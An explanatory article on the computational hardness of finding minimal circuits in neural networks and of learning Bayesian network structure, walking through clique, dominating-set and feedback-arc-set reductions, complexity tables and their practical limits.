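# Computational hardness in circuit discovery and what causal structure learning can teach about it

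## What are circuits, causal graphs and computational hardness?

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look for a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. In causal structure learning, an older field of statistics and computer science, researchers infer from data which variables cause which others. Both tasks require choosing one graph from an enormous number of candidates, and researchers have proved that many versions of each have no efficient algorithm unless some widely held conjectures are false.

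### Networks as graphs, circuits as parts of them

A neural network computes its output in many small steps, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. These steps can be drawn as a directed graph, called the network's computational graph, with a node for every component and an arrow, or edge, wherever one component's output feeds another. No chain of arrows leads back to where it started, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network into nodes. In a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, a node can be a single neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information from one position in the text to another) or a feature, meaning a direction in the network's internal activity that seems to represent something. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 144 attention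 heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) represents this model as a graph with about 32,000 edges.

A circuit is a subset of a network's computational graph that researchers propose as the part that produces a given behaviour. To test the proposal, they run the network with every component outside the circuit switched off. Later components still take input from the ones that are off, so each missing output has to be replaced with some value. Ablation uses a constant, either zero or the component's average activation over some set of inputs. Patching uses the component's activation on a different input.

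Conmy and colleagues score a circuit by patching, roughly as follows. They run the network on a corrupted input, in which the behaviour has no reason to appear, and store every activation. Then they run it on the real input, but overwrite each edge outside the circuit with its stored value. The output is a probability distribution over next words, and they measure how far it lies from the full model's distribution (with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of that gap), averaged over a dataset. A threshold turns the score into a pass or a fail. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write one such test as

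$$\| f_C(x \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x) \| \le \delta$$

Here $f_G$ is the full model, $f_C$ is the model with only the circuit $C$ active, $\alpha$ contains the values that replace everything outside $C$, and $\delta$ is the maximum tolerated error.

The best-known example is the indirect-object circuit. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads acting at particular positions in the sentence. These head-position pairs make up 1.1% of the total. Some of the heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

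Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a fixed offset. They instead replaced a component's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammatical information and removes the information about which name appeared twice. They also found backup heads, which copy the name only when the heads that normally do so have been removed. Removing only a backup head, or only a component with a good backup, therefore has little effect.

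What a passed test shows about a circuit depends on the inputs tested. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) distinguishes local circuits, which must match the model on given inputs, from global circuits, which must match it on every possible input. The indirect-object circuit is local because Wang and colleagues tested it on sentences built from 15 templates.

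### Causal graphs

A causal graph is also a DAG, but its nodes are variables and an arrow means that one variable directly causes another. In the lung cancer example from *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021), smoking causes cancer and cancer causes a cloudy X-ray, which gives the chain Smoker → Cancer → XRay.

Suppose 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have cancer, and that an X-ray comes out cloudy for 90% of people with cancer and 5% of people without. Then 13.5% of smokers have a cloudy X-ray against about 5.9% of non-smokers, so smoking and X-rays are associated. But among people with cancer the figure is 90% whether or not they smoke, and among people without cancer it is 5%. Once we know whether someone has cancer, knowing whether they smoke doesn't help us predict their X-ray. The chain implies that XRay is independent of Smoker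 given Cancer, which is called conditional independence.

d-separation is the rule for reading such independencies off the graph. Take two variables and a set S of other variables that we already know. S d-separates the two if it blocks every path between them, and there are two ways to block a path. If the path runs through a node in the ordinary way, as a link in a chain or as a common cause, then knowing that node blocks it. If two arrows of the path meet head to head at a node, the node is a collider, and there the rule reverses: the path is blocked as long as we know neither the collider nor anything downstream of it. On the smoking chain there is one path and Cancer is an ordinary link, so Cancer d-separates Smoker from XRay and the empty set does not. Add air pollution as a second cause of cancer and Cancer becomes a collider between Pollution and Smoker. The two causes may be unrelated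 in the population and still become related among patients, since a patient who never smoked is more likely to have breathed bad air.

What ties the graph to the data is the Markov condition, which says that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. It amounts to saying that every d-separation in the graph appears as an independence in the data. For the chain it lets the joint probability split into one factor per variable:

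$$P(\text{Smoker}, \text{Cancer}, \text{XRay}) = P(\text{Smoker})\, P(\text{Cancer} \mid \text{Smoker})\, P(\text{XRay} \mid \text{Cancer})$$

A structure learner infers the arrows from the independencies. Often the data cannot determine the direction of every arrow. For example, the reversed chain XRay → Cancer → Smoker is medically absurd, but it implies exactly the same independencies as the original.

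A network's computational graph is itself a causal graph, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one, with every component a possible step between input and output. Ablating a component is then a hard intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines as replacing the mechanism that determines a variable's value with a constant. The paper also notes that researchers can measure and manipulate the variables of a deep network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with brains, economies or the weather. Researchers in causal structure learning have data but not the graph, whereas circuit researchers have the whole graph and look for a small part of it that is enough for the behaviour they are studying.

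### Two unrelated meanings of "faithfulness"

Circuit faithfulness is the degree to which a proposed circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when one ablates or patches everything outside the circuit. Researchers measure it separately for each proposed circuit.

Causal faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the causal graph, and none from exact cancellation. It is the converse of the Markov condition, and it can fail. Kitson and colleagues give a small network in which the graph connects A and C, yet the probability that A is 0 is 1/4, the probability that C is 0 is 3/8, and the probability that both are 0 is 3/32, exactly the product. The same holds for the other combinations of values, so A and C are independent in the data even though d-separation does not imply it. A learner that inferred the graph from independences in the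 data would miss the connection.

A network can violate causal faithfulness and still contain a circuit with perfect circuit faithfulness. For example, two attention heads might read the same fact from the input and write equal and opposite amounts to the output. The fact would then have two causal routes to the output but no net effect on it, and causal faithfulness excludes this kind of cancellation. A circuit that omits both heads would still match the model exactly.

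### Complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The standard definitions, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, concern yes-or-no questions.

**P** contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in a number of steps at most polynomial in the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. One example is whether two whole numbers have a common factor greater than 1, which Euclid's algorithm can answer. Computer scientists treat problems in P as feasible.

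**NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that one can check in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. SAT is in NP because one can check a given assignment quickly, even though finding one that works may take a long search. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly everyone in the field believes that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

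A problem is **NP-hard** if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for all of them. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is NP-hard. A problem is **NP-complete** if it is NP-hard and is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete, and so is vertex cover, which can be pictured as deciding whether $k$ guards posted at junctions can watch every street on a map, if each guard watches all the streets that meet at their junction.

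**coNP** is like NP, except that "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have evidence that is quick to check. An example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment, since a single assignment that makes it false proves the answer is "no".

The **second level of the polynomial hierarchy**, written $\Sigma_2^p$, contains problems of the form "is there a choice such that a condition holds for all inputs?" One example is deciding whether the first half of a formula's variables can be set so that the formula is true however the second half is set. Even verifying a given choice is a coNP problem. The same "for all inputs" condition separates global circuits from local ones. We can check a candidate local circuit for one input by running it and comparing its output with the model's. A global circuit has to agree with the model on every input, and $m$ binary input variables give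 $2^m$ possible inputs.

Sometimes a problem's running time grows steeply only with one quantity that stays small in practice. A problem is **fixed-parameter tractable** if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $n$ is the input size, $k$ is the chosen parameter, $f$ can grow arbitrarily fast, and the exponent $c$ does not depend on $k$. Vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable when $k$ is the number of guards. Every unwatched street needs a guard on at least one of its two ends, so an algorithm can pick any such street, try a guard at each end, and continue from each choice with one guard fewer. With ten guards, there are at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences of choices to try, however large the map.

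For **W[1]-hard** problems, researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. The classic example is the clique problem, which asks whether a group of $n$ people contains $k$ who all know one another. The running time of every known algorithm for this problem has an exponent of $n$ that grows with $k$. Trying every group of ten among a thousand people, for example, would mean checking about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups. Keeping $k$ small therefore helps much less than it does with the guards.

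One can also settle for a nearly optimal answer, which works for vertex cover. Picking an unwatched street and posting guards at both ends, then repeating until every street is watched, uses at most twice the minimum number of guards. Finding the largest clique is an example of **inapproximability**, because no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a clique within any fixed factor of the largest size unless P = NP. Adolfi and colleagues use the word more broadly, also considering algorithms that miss the optimum by at most a fixed amount or are right most of the time.

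All of these classes concern the worst case, since the running time at size $n$ is the maximum over all inputs of that size. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is both fast and correct on every instance. A proof of NP-hardness doesn't establish whether the instances people meet in practice are hard or easy. SAT, for example, is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers do well on many practical problems.

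It is still unclear whether trained networks have some structure, such as redundancy, that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues analyzed the worst case because so little is known about which assumptions would be safe. They allow that such structure might exist, but judge that the experimental evidence counts against it. That evidence is indirect, because it is largely that heuristics disagree with each other or return circuits with poor faithfulness, which could also happen on easy instances if the heuristics are weak.

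### Why anyone wants small circuits

The whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit, but it is useless as an explanation. As Geiger and colleagues point out, we already know every low-level causal fact about a network because we have all its weights, yet this knowledge explains nothing to a human reader. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists uses for the field that include monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing its mechanisms and predicting what it will do in untested situations. All of these require a description short enough for a person or a program to work with. Hadad and colleagues call it a common convention that smaller circuits are easier to interpret. This is reasonable, though thirty components with clear roles could be easier to follow than ten tangled ones, and "smallest" has more than one definition.

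The size requirement also creates the search problem. Each of $n$ components is either in the circuit or out of it, so there are $2^n$ possible subsets. That is about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, and a number with more than 9,600 digits for the 32,000 edges considered by Conmy and colleagues. These are too many to check one by one, but a large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. A road map can have exponentially many routes between two towns, yet a navigation program finds the shortest quickly because the problem's structure lets it rule out most routes without checking them. To show that finding small circuits is hard, one has to prove that no such shortcut works for every network.

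## How hard is it to find a minimal circuit?

Adolfi and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this question, using multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), simple neural networks that are also components of transformers. An MLP's neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, sums them, and adds a constant called its bias. It outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output neuron instead outputs 1 if its total is positive and 0 otherwise.

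In this setting a circuit is a set of neurons with all the connections among them. A neuron outside the circuit sends nothing onward, which amounts to zero ablation. The central problem is called the bounded local sufficient circuit problem. Given an MLP $M$ with $|M|$ neurons, an input $x$ and a whole number $u \le |M|$, find a circuit $C$ with

$$|C| \le u \quad \text{and} \quad C(x) = M(x)$$

or report that there is none. The problem is "bounded" because of the size limit and "sufficient" because the circuit has to produce the output on its own. An algorithm that found the smallest circuit would settle the question for every $u$ at once, so finding the smallest is at least as hard.

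The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed circuit by counting its neurons and running it once on $x$. Proving that it is also NP-hard requires a reduction, which rewrites every instance of a known NP-hard problem as a circuit query.

### A clique disguised as a circuit

The main reduction starts from the clique problem. A small example is deciding whether a group of four people includes three who all know each other. If Ana, Ben and Cal all know each other, and Dee knows only Cal, the answer is yes.

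The corresponding network has ten neurons in four layers: one input neuron, one neuron for each of the four people, one for each of the four acquaintances, and one output neuron. The input neuron feeds every person neuron, each person neuron feeds the acquaintance neurons that involve that person, and every acquaintance neuron feeds the output neuron. Every connection has weight 1. An acquaintance neuron has bias −1, so it outputs 1 if both of its people are active (1 + 1 − 1) and 0 if only one is (1 − 1). The output neuron has bias −2, so its total is positive only if at least three acquaintance neurons are active. When the input is 1, all four acquaintance neurons in the full network are active, so the output neuron's total is 4 − 2 = 2 and it outputs 1.

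A circuit of at most eight neurons that also outputs 1 needs the input neuron, the output neuron and three acquaintance neurons. With fewer acquaintance neurons, the output would be 0. That leaves room for only three people, who must all know each other to account for the three acquaintances. Ana, Ben and Cal do, and the circuit containing them and their three acquaintance neurons has exactly eight neurons. Any other choice of three acquaintances, such as Ana–Ben, Ana–Cal and Cal–Dee, involves all four people and needs nine neurons.

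Suppose instead that Ana and Ben have never met. The network then has nine neurons and still outputs 1, but only with all nine. There is no group of three mutual acquaintances, so there is no circuit of eight neurons. For a clique of $k$ people, the output bias becomes $-(k(k-1)/2 - 1)$ and the size limit $k(k-1)/2 + k + 2$. Building the network takes polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for finding circuits would give a fast algorithm for finding cliques, and P would equal NP.

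The same construction shows that the search remains hard even when the network is shallow, its weights are small and the circuit is tiny. However many people there are, the network has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight above 1. Its largest bias and the size of the requested circuit depend only on $k$. An algorithm whose running time grew polynomially with the size of the network, and steeply only with depth, weights, biases and circuit size, would make the W[1]-hard clique problem fixed-parameter tractable in $k$. The circuit problem is therefore W[1]-hard when parameterized by all these quantities together.

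Adolfi and colleagues did find that the problem is tractable when parameterized by the total number of neurons, or by depth and width together. Neither result helps much, because depth times width caps the total number of neurons, and the algorithm in both cases tries every subset.

### Other questions about circuits

Interpretability researchers also want to know which neurons are necessary for a behaviour, or how many they can remove before it breaks. The table gives the complexity of each query for one input and for all possible inputs, along with the problems used in the main reductions. The class $\Pi_2^p$ contains the problems in $\Sigma_2^p$ with their "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

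| Query | What it asks for | One input | Every input | Reduced from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most $u$ neurons that give the model's output on their own | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | Clique, vertex cover; minimum DNF tautology for every input |
| Ablation | At most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | Clique, dominating set |
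| Clamping | At most $u$ neurons that change the output when held at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | Clique, dominating set |
| Patching | At most $k$ neurons that, with activations from input $y$, turn the output for $x$ into the output for $y$ | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | Dominating set |
| Necessary circuit | At most $k$ neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | Hitting set |
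| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any $k$ neurons from a set $H$ | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in $\Pi_2^p$ | Clique, by way of ablation |
| Counting | The number of sufficient circuits within a size limit | #P-complete | #P-hard | Counting cliques |

For a single input, the ablation query is to find a small blocking set, which is a set of components whose removal from the full model makes the faithfulness test fail. The robustness query is to decide whether no such set exists, so the two queries have opposite answers. The global ablation query requires that removing the neurons change the output on every input, while removing a blocking set for a global faithfulness test only has to change it on at least one.

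Patching is hard because the dominating set problem reduces to it. That problem asks for a few people such that everyone else knows at least one of them. In the reduction, each person has a neuron, plus a second one that stays on only while the first neurons of that person and all their acquaintances are on. The patch has to switch off all the second neurons, so for each person it must reach that person or one of their acquaintances. Patching is W[2]-hard in parameters such as depth and patch size, which is thought to be worse than W[1]-hard. The hardness of finding necessary circuits comes from a similar problem, hitting set, which asks for a few items such that every list in a given collection contains at least one of them. In that reduction, each list becomes a separate sufficient circuit.

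The number of adequate circuits matters because a search that stops at any one of them should do well if there are many. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, such as how many assignments make a logical formula true. A fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem would also give fast algorithms for every problem in NP and $\Sigma_2^p$. This hardness applies to exact counts, and one can still estimate the share of subsets that pass the test by sampling subsets at random, provided that the share isn't tiny.

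### Why "for every input" makes the problem harder

A global sufficient circuit has to satisfy

$$\exists C \;\; \forall x : \; C(x) = M(x)$$

so the search for a circuit comes on top of a check that is itself coNP-hard. To show that this extra difficulty is real, Adolfi and colleagues started from a problem about logical formulas. The formula is a list of conditions joined by "or", and it is true under every assignment. Can $k$ of the conditions do the job alone? For example, "$a$, or not-$a$ and $b$, or not-$a$" is always true and stays so without the middle condition.

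The reduction turns each condition into a pair of neurons and makes the network output 1 whenever at least one condition holds. Every assignment of the variables satisfies some condition, so the output is always 1. An additional neuron forces every faithful circuit to keep all the neurons for the variables, so only conditions can be removed. A circuit that keeps $k$ conditions is faithful exactly when those $k$ still cover every assignment. Finding such a circuit involves two searches, one for the $k$ conditions to keep and one for any assignment they fail to cover.

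Robustness on one input means that, for every small set of neurons, removing the set leaves the output unchanged. Global robustness requires this for every input, which only adds a second "for every". A counterexample is therefore a single set and a single input on which removing that set changes the output, and it can be checked quickly. This puts global robustness in coNP. Since it is also coNP-hard, it is coNP-complete, which is a tighter result than the $\Pi_2^p$ bound in the table.

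The gap affects which tools apply in practice. Because the local problem is NP-complete, a program can efficiently translate it into a SAT formula and pass it to a solver. No efficient translation to SAT exists for the global problem unless NP = $\Sigma_2^p$.

### Settling for an approximate answer

Since researchers rarely need the smallest circuit, Adolfi and colleagues also considered five weaker guarantees. An additive guarantee means the circuit exceeds the minimum size by at most a fixed number of neurons. Another guarantee is an approximation scheme, which finds a circuit within any chosen percentage of the minimum size in polynomial time, but takes longer as the percentage shrinks.

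For sufficient circuits, a reduction from vertex cover rules out a polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = NP. It also rules out an additive guarantee. A polynomial-time algorithm that always came within five neurons of the minimum would be within 1% whenever the minimum was at least 500. Brute force could handle smaller minimums in polynomial time, though with a very large exponent. Combining the two methods would give an approximation scheme.

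The reduction does not rule out efficiently finding a circuit at most twice the minimum size, because in the networks it builds, the whole network is already less than twice as large as the smallest circuit. The results for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits are stronger, because dominating set and hitting set are hard to approximate within any constant factor, under the usual conjectures. Judging by the existing proofs, small blocking sets may therefore be harder to approximate than small sufficient circuits.

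The remaining three guarantees allow for error or luck. An algorithm might be wrong on only a small number of inputs of each size, make random choices and be right with high probability, or always be right but only usually be fast. The argument against all three is a proof sketch that relies on several further conjectures. The first of these guarantees limits the number of errors, not their frequency. Because the number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, an algorithm that failed on one network in a thousand would make far too many errors to qualify, so the result does not rule out such an algorithm.

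All the guarantees about closeness to the optimum concern circuit size. Another way to relax the problem is to accept slightly unfaithful circuits, which Adolfi and colleagues leave for future work.

### What is tractable, and what is still open

A quasi-minimal circuit matches the model on given inputs and has one known neuron whose removal breaks it. A form of binary search finds both the circuit and the neuron in polynomial time. The same holds for a quasi-minimal version of patching. However, a quasi-minimal circuit can be much larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network of six components in which one component alone computes the output, yet a circuit with five of the six is still quasi-minimal.

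Another easy query is finding "gnostic" neurons, which respond above some threshold to every input in one set and below it to every input in another. This is easy because an algorithm can run the network once on each input and check each neuron separately. In the hard queries, whether a neuron is worth keeping depends on which other neurons are kept.

Checking local robustness is manageable if the set $H$ of possible backup components is small. If $H$ has fifteen components, there are only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ subsets to remove and test. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global version is tractable when both $H$ and the number of input neurons are small, but leave open whether a small $H$ alone is enough.

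A simple construction indicates that checking whether a set of neurons $H$ can be removed without changing the output on any input is hard, even when $H$ contains a single neuron. Suppose a network evaluates a logical formula on its inputs, and we add a neuron $v$ that always outputs 1. The output neuron gives 1 if the formula is true and $v$ is on, and 0 otherwise. Without $v$ the output is always 0, so removing $v$ makes no difference exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula has no such assignment is coNP-complete.

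The most important open case is finding a subset-minimal circuit with no size limit. Such a circuit can be large, as long as no group of neurons can be removed without breaking it. With a size limit, the local problem is NP-complete, but nobody knows whether dropping the limit makes it feasible. Deleting neurons one at a time until none can be removed individually is fast, but it can miss a pair that could be removed together. The complexity of finding global quasi-minimal circuits and of approximating the smallest subset-minimal circuits is also unknown.

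### Related results about inputs

The study of circuits grew out of earlier work on explaining a model's decisions by its inputs. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagined a journal that uses a classifier to reject papers, and formalized the explanations an author might demand. For MLPs, finding the smallest change that would get the paper accepted is NP-complete. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the rejection whatever the others are, called a minimum sufficient reason, is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Counting the ways of filling in the unspecified features that lead to acceptance is #P-complete.

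Barceló and colleagues proposed that one class of models is more interpretable than another if such queries are easier to answer for the first. All three queries are easier for decision trees than for MLPs. Finding the smallest change and the sufficient reason is also easier for a single-layer perceptron, where both take polynomial time, but counting is as hard as it is for deep networks.

A sufficient reason concerns a single decision but has the same complexity as a global circuit, because the omitted features may take any value, which brings back the "for every". A local circuit avoids this because each omitted neuron has one fixed replacement value. The "for every" would return, even for one input, if the circuit had to stay faithful for a range of replacement values, as one of the tests in Hadad and colleagues requires.

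Adolfi and colleagues used their techniques to strengthen the earlier result by showing that finding a minimum sufficient reason remains NP-hard with only one hidden layer. Others have extended the work on inputs to different kinds of model in *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025).

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a problem close to circuit discovery: when one can remove an input, such as a sensor or a form field, without changing any decision of a fixed system. Checking one removal is coNP-complete when a compact logical circuit describes the system. If every combination of input values can occur, the smallest set of inputs to keep is unique and consists of every input that can change a decision on its own. If some combinations never occur, there may be several sets to choose from. For example, if two sensors always agree,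 either one could be kept. Choosing a set within a size limit is then $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The theorem doesn't cover neurons inside a network, but they resemble this second case because they all respond to the same input and many combinations of activations never occur.

Simas also illustrates the gap between local and global tests with a digit classifier that takes sixteen image blocks as input, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to preserve every prediction on 510 distinct held-out inputs, but the minimum across all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) combinations is fifteen. The classifier is built from decision trees, so this minimum could be found by comparing the regions that their leaves cover, without billions of runs.

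### Do the results apply to trained networks?

These proofs use networks built to encode graphs and formulas rather than trained networks, so they leave open whether trained networks are among the hard cases.

The clique construction works with patching as well as with zero ablation, which many researchers avoid because zero can be an unnatural value. On the input 0, every neuron in the ten-neuron network outputs 0, so replacing the omitted neurons with their activations on that input has the same effect as deleting them.

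The proofs also treat each neuron as a unit, whereas many studies of language models use attention heads or larger blocks. Adolfi and colleagues point out that transformers contain MLPs, so the results are relevant to neuron-level searches in transformers. The results do not directly cover a search over heads alone. Coarser units make the graph smaller, but 144 heads still have far too many subsets to try them all.

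Binary outputs are a more serious simplification. In practice, a circuit passes if its output is close enough to the model's. When outputs are 0 or 1, any tolerance below 1 requires an exact match, so the problem with tolerance includes the exact problem as a special case and is just as hard in the worst case. Networks with continuous outputs might still be easier. Adolfi and colleagues note precedents for both outcomes. Linear programming is tractable with continuous variables and NP-complete when the variables must be 0 or 1, but finding the shortest network of lines that joins a set of points is hard in both its continuous and grid-based forms. In circuit discovery, each neuron is either kept or removed, even when the outputs are continuous.

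The main argument for taking the worst case seriously is that experimental results resemble what the theory predicts. The automated method of Conmy and colleagues removes one component at a time and runs in polynomial time, so we should not expect it to find minimal circuits in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can contain superfluous components and fail on new inputs, as the circuits researchers find in practice often do.

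Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems, because an exact solver with unlimited time could produce circuits that fail in the same ways. The eleven blocks in the digit example are the true minimum for the held-out inputs, but they still fail on other inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how swapping in different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit, which could happen even if each circuit were the smallest one for its own examples. These failures come from testing on a limited set of inputs, so more computing power for the search would not prevent them. Superfluous components are better evidence, since an exact solver would leave none. A more direct test would be to run exact solvers on small trained networks and measure how the running time grows.

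Redundancy, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, might make the search easier in trained networks, because a heuristic is more likely to find one of many adequate circuits. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but point out that the circuits are then competing explanations. A faithful circuit found this way may also not be the smallest.

Some evidence about the checking half of the global problem is encouraging. Hadad and colleagues join a network to a copy of the proposed circuit so that both receive the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, to certify that their outputs stay close. On standard vision models, this works for every input in small continuous regions around known inputs. Nobody has certified a circuit for a large language model on every possible input this way.

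In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that large models are hard to interpret and propose studying a smaller model that works the same way. Their method compares the internal representations of two models after altering components that do not matter for the task. On the indirect-object task, it scores Pythia models of widely varying sizes as similar to one another and much less similar to GPT-2. If a 160-million-parameter model uses the same procedure as one with 2.8 billion, researchers need to interpret only the smaller one. However, the method relies on circuits that earlier studies found in each model to decide which components are safe to alter, so it does not yet avoid the search in the large model.

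## When is learning a causal graph hard, and when is it not?

Causal structure learning has far more candidates to search than circuit discovery. Eight components have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, but eight variables can form more than 780 billion DAGs. Robinson published a formula for this number in 1973, which Kitson and colleagues include in their survey. If $D(n)$ is the number of DAGs on $n$ variables, then

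$$D(n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} (-1)^{m+1}\, 2^{m(n-m)} \binom{n}{m}\, D(n-m), \qquad D(0) = 1$$

Every DAG has at least one node with no incoming arrows. For each $m$, the formula multiplies the number of ways to choose $m$ such nodes, the number of ways to draw arrows from them to the other $n-m$ nodes, and the number of DAGs on those others. This counts a DAG with several such nodes more than once, and the alternating signs correct for that. There are 3 DAGs on two variables, 25 on three, 543 on four, 29,281 on five and about 3.8 million on six.

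There are too many graphs to check them all, but as with the routes on a road map, that doesn't prove the problem is hard. Researchers have proved that one version is NP-hard and found an efficient algorithm for another that looks almost the same but differs in what the learner has to return.

### Finding the smallest Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a DAG in which every variable has a table of probabilities. The table has one row for each combination of values of the variable's parents, the variables with arrows into it, and each row lists the probability of each of the variable's values. If a variable has $r$ possible values and its parents have $q$ combinations, the table needs $(r-1)q$ numbers, called parameters, since the last probability in each row is 1 minus the sum of the others. For example, if Cancer is yes-or-no and has two yes-or-no parents, Smoker and Pollution, its table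 needs four parameters.

Extra arrows let a network represent more distributions but make the tables longer. Many learning algorithms therefore score graphs on both fit to the data and simplicity, and search for the highest-scoring graph.

Chickering proved in *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete* (1996) that this search is hard for a widely used Bayesian score. It is NP-complete to decide whether any network with at most $K$ parents per variable scores above a given threshold, even when $K$ is 2. However, the proof relies on an elaborate set of prior beliefs and a dataset with a single record, so learning might still have been easy with plenty of data and better-behaved scores.

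Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, showed that learning a Bayesian network remains hard however much data is available. Given enough data, almost all the scores in use rank networks that can represent the true distribution exactly above those that cannot, and among the networks that can, they rank the one with the fewest parameters highest. The learner's task is then to decide whether some DAG can represent the true distribution with at most $d$ parameters. This is NP-hard even if the learner knows the distribution and never has to estimate anything.

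### How the proof turns cycles into parameters

The reduction starts from the feedback arc set problem. Suppose that in a tournament Ann beat Bob, Bob beat Cal and Cal beat Ann. No ranking fits all three results, but if we ignore any one of them, a ranking fits the other two. The problem is to decide whether ignoring at most $k$ results can break every such cycle. It is NP-complete even if nobody plays more than three matches.

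Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2003) describe the construction in the earlier and shorter conference version of that paper. Each player becomes a variable with nine possible values. Each result "$i$ beat $j$" becomes a gadget, a small group of variables that connects $V_i$ to $V_j$. The core of the gadget is

$$V_i \to B \to C \leftarrow H \to F \to V_j, \qquad E \to F$$

The learner sees every variable except $H$. The gadget also has three variables with nine values each that point into $B$ and $E$. They make the tables so long that reversing any of the visible arrows would always make the network larger than necessary.

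Because $C$ and $F$ share a hidden cause, $H$, they stay dependent whichever other observed variables we condition on. A DAG without $H$ can represent this only with an arrow between $C$ and $F$, and either direction requires a second arrow. If the arrow points from $C$ to $F$, the DAG also needs one from $B$ to $F$, because $C$ is a collider between $B$ and $H$ in the true graph. Once we know $C$, learning $B$ gives us information about $H$ and therefore about $F$. If the arrow points from $F$ to $C$, the DAG needs one from $E$ to $C$ for the same reason.

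| Arrow between $C$ and $F$ | Additional arrow | Parameters for $C$ | Parameters for $F$ | Total | Directed path from $V_i$ to $V_j$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C \to F$ | $B \to F$ | 4 | 12 | 16 | Yes |
| $F \to C$ | $E \to C$ | 16 | 2 | 18 | No |

The totals differ because $C$ has three possible values, while $B$, $E$ and $F$ have two.

The 16-parameter wiring is smaller, but it contains a directed path from $V_i$ through $B$ and $F$ to $V_j$. If every gadget around a cycle of results had this wiring, the paths would form a directed cycle, and the network would not be a DAG. So at least one gadget in each cycle needs the 18-parameter wiring. The smallest network uses that wiring in as few gadgets as possible, and those gadgets correspond to a smallest set of results to ignore.

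For Ann, Bob and Cal, the construction has 24 visible variables. If every part used the wiring that needs fewer parameters, the network would have 654 parameters but would contain a cycle. The smallest DAG has 656, and the two extra parameters correspond to the one result that must be ignored. For a large tournament, a fast algorithm for finding the smallest DAG would also find the minimum number of results to ignore.

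### What the proof depends on

The hardness depends on both the hidden variables and the unknown order of the variables. If the learner could see $H$, it could return the true graph, which has no arrow between $C$ and $F$, so it would not have to choose a direction. If it knew whether $C$ came before $F$, it would know which wiring to use.

The problem can be tractable in two cases. If the visible variables have exactly the independencies of some DAG, and no variable has more than a known number of parents, a polynomial number of independence tests is enough to find the best network. If the order of the variables is known, there is also an efficient algorithm, provided that the distribution satisfies causal faithfulness for some DAG, which may include hidden variables. Chickering and colleagues thought that these conditions were unlikely to hold in most real problems.

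Finding the smallest network is still NP-hard if we assume only causal faithfulness, because the distribution in the reduction is faithful to the graph that includes the hidden variables.

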